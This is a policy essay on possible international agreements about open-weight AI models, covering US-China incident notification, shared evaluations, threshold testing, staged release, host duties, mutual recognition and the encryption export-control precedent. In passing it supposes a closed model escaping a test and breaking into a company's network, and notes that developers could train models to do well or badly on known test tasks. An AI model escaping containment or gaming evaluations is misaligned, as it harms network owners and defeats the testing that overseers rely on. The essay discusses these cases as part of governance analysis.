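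Open weights fit these criteria well, especially for countries with no institute to test the models they download. Chip distribution is a more surprising entry on the list of lower benefits, but the few countries that make advanced chips can act without waiting for others.

The table sets out six possible agreements.

| Agreement | What members must verify | Who could cheat | How many states it needs |
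|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | That each government reports what it knows in time | A government that wants to hide a failure or exploit a flaw | Two, if they are the United States and China |
| Shared evaluation methods | That each institute ran the agreed tests properly | A developer that trains its model for the test | Two; others can copy the methods |
| Tests above a threshold | Which models are above it, and that testing came before publication | A developer that understates its model's abilities | Every state with a developer near the threshold |
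| Staged release | That early recipients keep the weights secure | Any recipient | The same states |
| Duties on hosts and distributors | That they check customers and act on abuse | Hosts, and customers with false identities | Most states with large data centres |
| Mutual recognition of tests | That the foreign institute is competent and independent | A government that passes its own companies' models too easily | Two |

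### Incident notification

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a basic version of incident notification during Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese list of outcomes, says the governments agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical, except that it calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and says the next exchange will take place "by" November.

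Neither the US nor China defined an incident. By 17 November they still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese state-linked account 玉渊谭天 had listed the details the two sides still needed to settle: which events to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share, what to do about a government that fails to report, and how to define a major risk in common terms.

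A warning would work differently for closed and open models. Suppose a closed American model escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese company's network. The developer has the logs and can shut the model down, so the American government could promptly warn Beijing, explaining what happened and that it was an accident. But it could also stay silent, and Beijing might never find out which model was responsible.

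If someone uses an open model for the same attack, the developer may not know about it. The victim, a security company or a cloud host will probably notice first, so the channel would need a way to collect reports from them. OpenAI has proposed similar but broader secure channels between governments and the operators of critical infrastructure. The receiving government could check a warning about an open model by testing the same weights, which makes false alarms less of a problem, but it couldn't ask anyone to switch the model off.

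Governments would be most tempted to break an agreement to share warnings when a model finds a serious flaw in widely used software, because an intelligence service may want to exploit the flaw before reporting it. No inspection would reliably detect this. Each government would have to decide that receiving warnings matters more than keeping its own secrets, and sharing reports of small incidents is probably the best way to start.

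### Whether the November dialogue took place

The two countries had already discussed AI before the summit. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that they had held their first AI dialogue during a recent round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). People involved on the Chinese side told 玉渊谭天 that time had been very short and that both governments planned to discuss specific questions in November.

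On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the US-China dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That exchange could have led to a discussion of open weights.

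Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, and that Trump listed "super intelligence" among the areas for stronger cooperation. But Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

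Bessent described the most specific result the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. The Chinese account includes only Xi's general point about human control, so the two governments may describe this agreement differently.

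None of these accounts reports a separate session of the AI dialogue. Officials may have held one privately, counted the leaders' conversation as the session, or postponed it. On 24 November, Caixin published an opinion piece, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), with a photo caption that still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. The November session therefore remains unconfirmed, and there is no public sign that the two governments ever discussed open weights. Bessent mentioned "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, but he presented America's technological lead, rather than an agreement with Beijing, as the best defence against them.

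Abiri suggests that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. This is close to what Bessent said he expected, so it may be realistic. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in December.

### Shared evaluation methods

Two institutes can test the same model and reach different conclusions because they measured different things. Özcan and colleagues give an example from biology. The US National Academies mainly studied specialised tools for designing proteins and similar molecules, and found that these could not produce a pandemic pathogen by themselves. The research organisation RAND studied general language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance. Both thought that an attacker still needed considerable expertise, but a minister who read only one of the reports would have a very different sense of urgency depending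 on which one it was.

A shared method would specify the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and whether its safeguards are on. Özcan and colleagues want AI safety institutes to lead this work, because formal international standards take too long. They point to the British institute's "safety case", in which a developer makes a precise claim about a model's safety and backs it with evidence and argument. But the institutes don't all have the same priorities. Singapore's, for example, seems more interested in how particular applications behave than in the dangers of frontier models.

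The United States and China could share methods for testing models without sharing every test task. If developers knew the exact tasks, they could train their models to do well or badly on them, and some tasks would help an attacker. Özcan and colleagues suggest that institutes work with their countries' security agencies to turn classified findings into guidance that foreigners can use. Each side would then have to trust a summary of evidence it couldn't see, which may be too much to ask at first. Tests based on software flaws that developers have already fixed would be easier to start with.

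Trust matters less once a model's weights are published, because an American institute could repeat a Chinese institute's tests on the same weights. With a closed model, even an institute that the developer has given access might not receive the version that customers use.

### Testing above a threshold

Governments could go further and require developers to submit the most capable models for testing before publishing the weights. But nobody knows for certain that a model has a dangerous ability until someone tests it. A workable agreement would therefore need a screening rule that is easy to apply, followed by a full evaluation of the models it selects.

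Size alone is a poor way to screen models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is far below the size limit in China's draft export controls despite its hacking ability. Distillation also makes training compute an unreliable guide to what a model can do. Governments could add a short standard test that developers run and report themselves, followed by a full evaluation of any model that scores above an agreed level. A developer could lie about its score, but anyone could repeat the short test once the weights were public.

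An open release that breaks the rules is easy to discover but impossible to reverse. A developer might hide an untested closed model for months, but could withdraw it once somebody noticed. An agreement on open models therefore has to deter developers in advance, for example by barring companies that skip testing from government contracts or by reviewing their next release more strictly.

Most developers near the frontier are in the United States and China, so an agreement between those two countries would cover most of the leading models. It would not cover Mistral, a French company, so blocking a release might delay public access to an ability only until Mistral published an equivalent model. Because EU law already requires tests of the largest models, adding the EU to the agreement would probably take less work than adding a country with no such law.

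### Staged release

Özcan and colleagues propose that a model should become more open only as evidence of its safety accumulates. Most models would remain freely available, and developers wouldn't have to withdraw old ones. If a new model exceeded a safety threshold but would be valuable to science, only verified researchers could download it. Others might experiment on it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them its weights. A few models might be too dangerous even for these limited forms of access.

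The sandbox is the most useful part of the proposal for international agreements, because only its operator has to guard the weights, rather than every university that uses the model. But researchers can do only what the sandbox permits and depend on the operator to keep it running. Özcan and colleagues want developers who believe in openness to help pay for sandboxes.

A model could also move up a tier if its developer found safeguards that still work after the model is published. Özcan and colleagues describe three approaches. A developer can train the model to resist tampering, encrypt its parameters so that only authorised users can modify it, or use "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge while keeping the rest. They accept that all three are at an early stage. A tier that depends on them should probably stay empty until outside testers have spent time trying to break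 them.

Stages can also be periods of time, like the two weeks in which Z.ai's partners tested GLM-5.3. Nobody can restrict an open release afterwards, so the developer should say beforehand which results would stop it. Otherwise the early stage gives defenders a useful warning but doesn't work as a safety check.

An American institute and a Chinese one could each receive the other country's open models a month before release. The developer would give up little, since it is about to give the weights to everyone. However, a security agency might spend the month learning to attack with the model. Hosting the model for the institute instead of sharing the weights early would reduce that risk, because the developer could see what the institute was doing. But the institute might not want to reveal its tests to a foreign company.

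### Hosts and distributors

States could agree that the cloud companies hosting open models must check the identity of customers who rent a lot of computing power, act on reports of abuse, and tell other hosts about customers they have banned. Inspectors could test compliance by posing as suspicious customers, as some regulators do with banks.

Distributors already do some checking. Özcan and colleagues mention Guardian, a security tool that scans models on Hugging Face and has found vulnerabilities in thousands of them. But it looks for problems such as hidden malicious code, which would harm the person who downloads the model. A distributor can't tell from such a scan whether that person intends to harm somebody else.

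Agreement among a few large distributors could slow the spread of a flagged model for a few days, long enough for software companies to prepare. It wouldn't stop determined users, who can share files directly. Duties on hosts would work for longer, but many more countries would have to join. An agreement would need to cover less for closed models, since the developer usually approves the hosts and can withdraw its permission.

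### Mutual recognition of tests

Governments already recognise one another's tests of many products, but a tested model can change before anyone uses it. For open weights, the testing institute can solve this simply by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file with its results. A hash is a short code that changes if someone alters even one number in the file. Anyone who downloads the weights can calculate the hash again and confirm that the institute tested the same file.

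This doesn't work for a model behind an API, because customers can't examine the file the developer is running. The foreign regulator has to trust the developer or send inspectors. Mutual recognition is therefore technically easier for open models, although a mistaken certificate does more lasting damage when the model is open.

Governments would find it easier to accept each other's measurements of a model than each other's decisions about releasing it. Britain and China might both accept a figure for how far Kimi K3 got in a simulated attack, and still disagree about whether a model that capable is too dangerous to publish. Sharing measurements would save developers from repeating the same tests while leaving each government free to set its own limit. Two states are enough to begin, and allies are likely to go first because they already test some models together.

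### Objections from both sides

Advocates of openness object that thresholds protect the leading companies. Tests take money and time, which large companies can spare more easily than new ones. Large companies would also gain if a free competing model failed the tests, and they employ many of the experts who would design them. Özcan and colleagues concede part of this when they write that a sound safety policy might leave most of the world without access to some models.

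This objection is serious against a ban but weaker against a test, provided that governments pay for it, apply it to closed models too, and let the developer publish if the institute doesn't finish within a month. A company that can afford to train a model near the frontier can usually wait that long. A university that fine-tunes someone else's model can't always wait, and a broad threshold could unintentionally cover it. Governments could exempt modified versions unless they do much better than the original on the screening test. They would also have to revise the threshold as training gets cheaper, or it would gradually cover companies it was never meant for.

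Advocates of restriction object that voluntary tests don't bind the developer who matters. Özcan and colleagues provide good evidence for this. Meta published its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed Opus 4 model might help someone make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but nobody was required to check before its release.

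The best reply is that voluntary testing can lead to tests required by law. Moonshot and Z.ai both allowed time for outside tests in 2026, which showed that an open developer could wait and still attract users. If Beijing adopted its draft export controls, it could make a safety test a condition of the automatic licence without negotiating a treaty, and an understanding with Washington might give it a reason to do so. But voluntary tests can't stop a new company that is based in a country outside the agreement and expects to become famous by ignoring it. The members would have to rely on the preparation time they had gained.

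### The encryption precedent

Opponents of controls on open models often cite the American attempt to restrict encryption software in the 1990s. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. US law treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. Officials readily approved only weaker versions, commonly with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. Netscape made one version of its web browser for Americans and another, with weaker encryption, for foreigners. In 1995 a French researcher broke the weaker encryption in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

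The controls were even less effective against code that people gave away. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether he had illegally exported a munition, then closed the case in 1996 without charges. Because the rules didn't cover printed books, MIT Press published PGP's source code on paper in 1995. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program.

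The restrictions also faced a lawsuit from Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech protected by the US Constitution, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court withdrew the panel's decision so that more judges could hear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. From January 2000, people could publish encryption source code online if they told the government where to find it. China's proposed automatic licence for open models is rather similar to this rule.

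International coordination didn't close the gap. In 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls, agreed on common limits for encryption products, but the limits exempted software in the public domain. The weak versions of encryption also caused harm long after the policy ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick some browsers into using them.

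The comparison with model weights is strongest after publication. In both cases, people can copy the files faster than officials can find them, and foreigners who are refused an American product can get something similar elsewhere. The two differ a good deal before publication, because one programmer could write PGP on an ordinary computer, while a frontier model needs a large data centre and a company that can pay for it. Governments know who most of these companies are and can talk to them before a release.

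Courts may also treat model weights differently from source code. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but nobody can learn how a model works just by reading its weights. Kimi K3's weights would fill more than 500 million pages at 3,000 characters a page. An American court might still protect their publication, so a mandatory test would carry some legal risk in the United States that it wouldn't carry in China.

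Encryption mostly protects the people who use it, so its spread made online shopping and private messages safer, while much of the downside fell on police and intelligence agencies. A model that can find software flaws helps whoever uses it first, whether to fix the flaws or exploit them. The failure of encryption controls is therefore good evidence against trying to recall or contain published weights, but little evidence for or against a month of testing while one company still holds the only copy.
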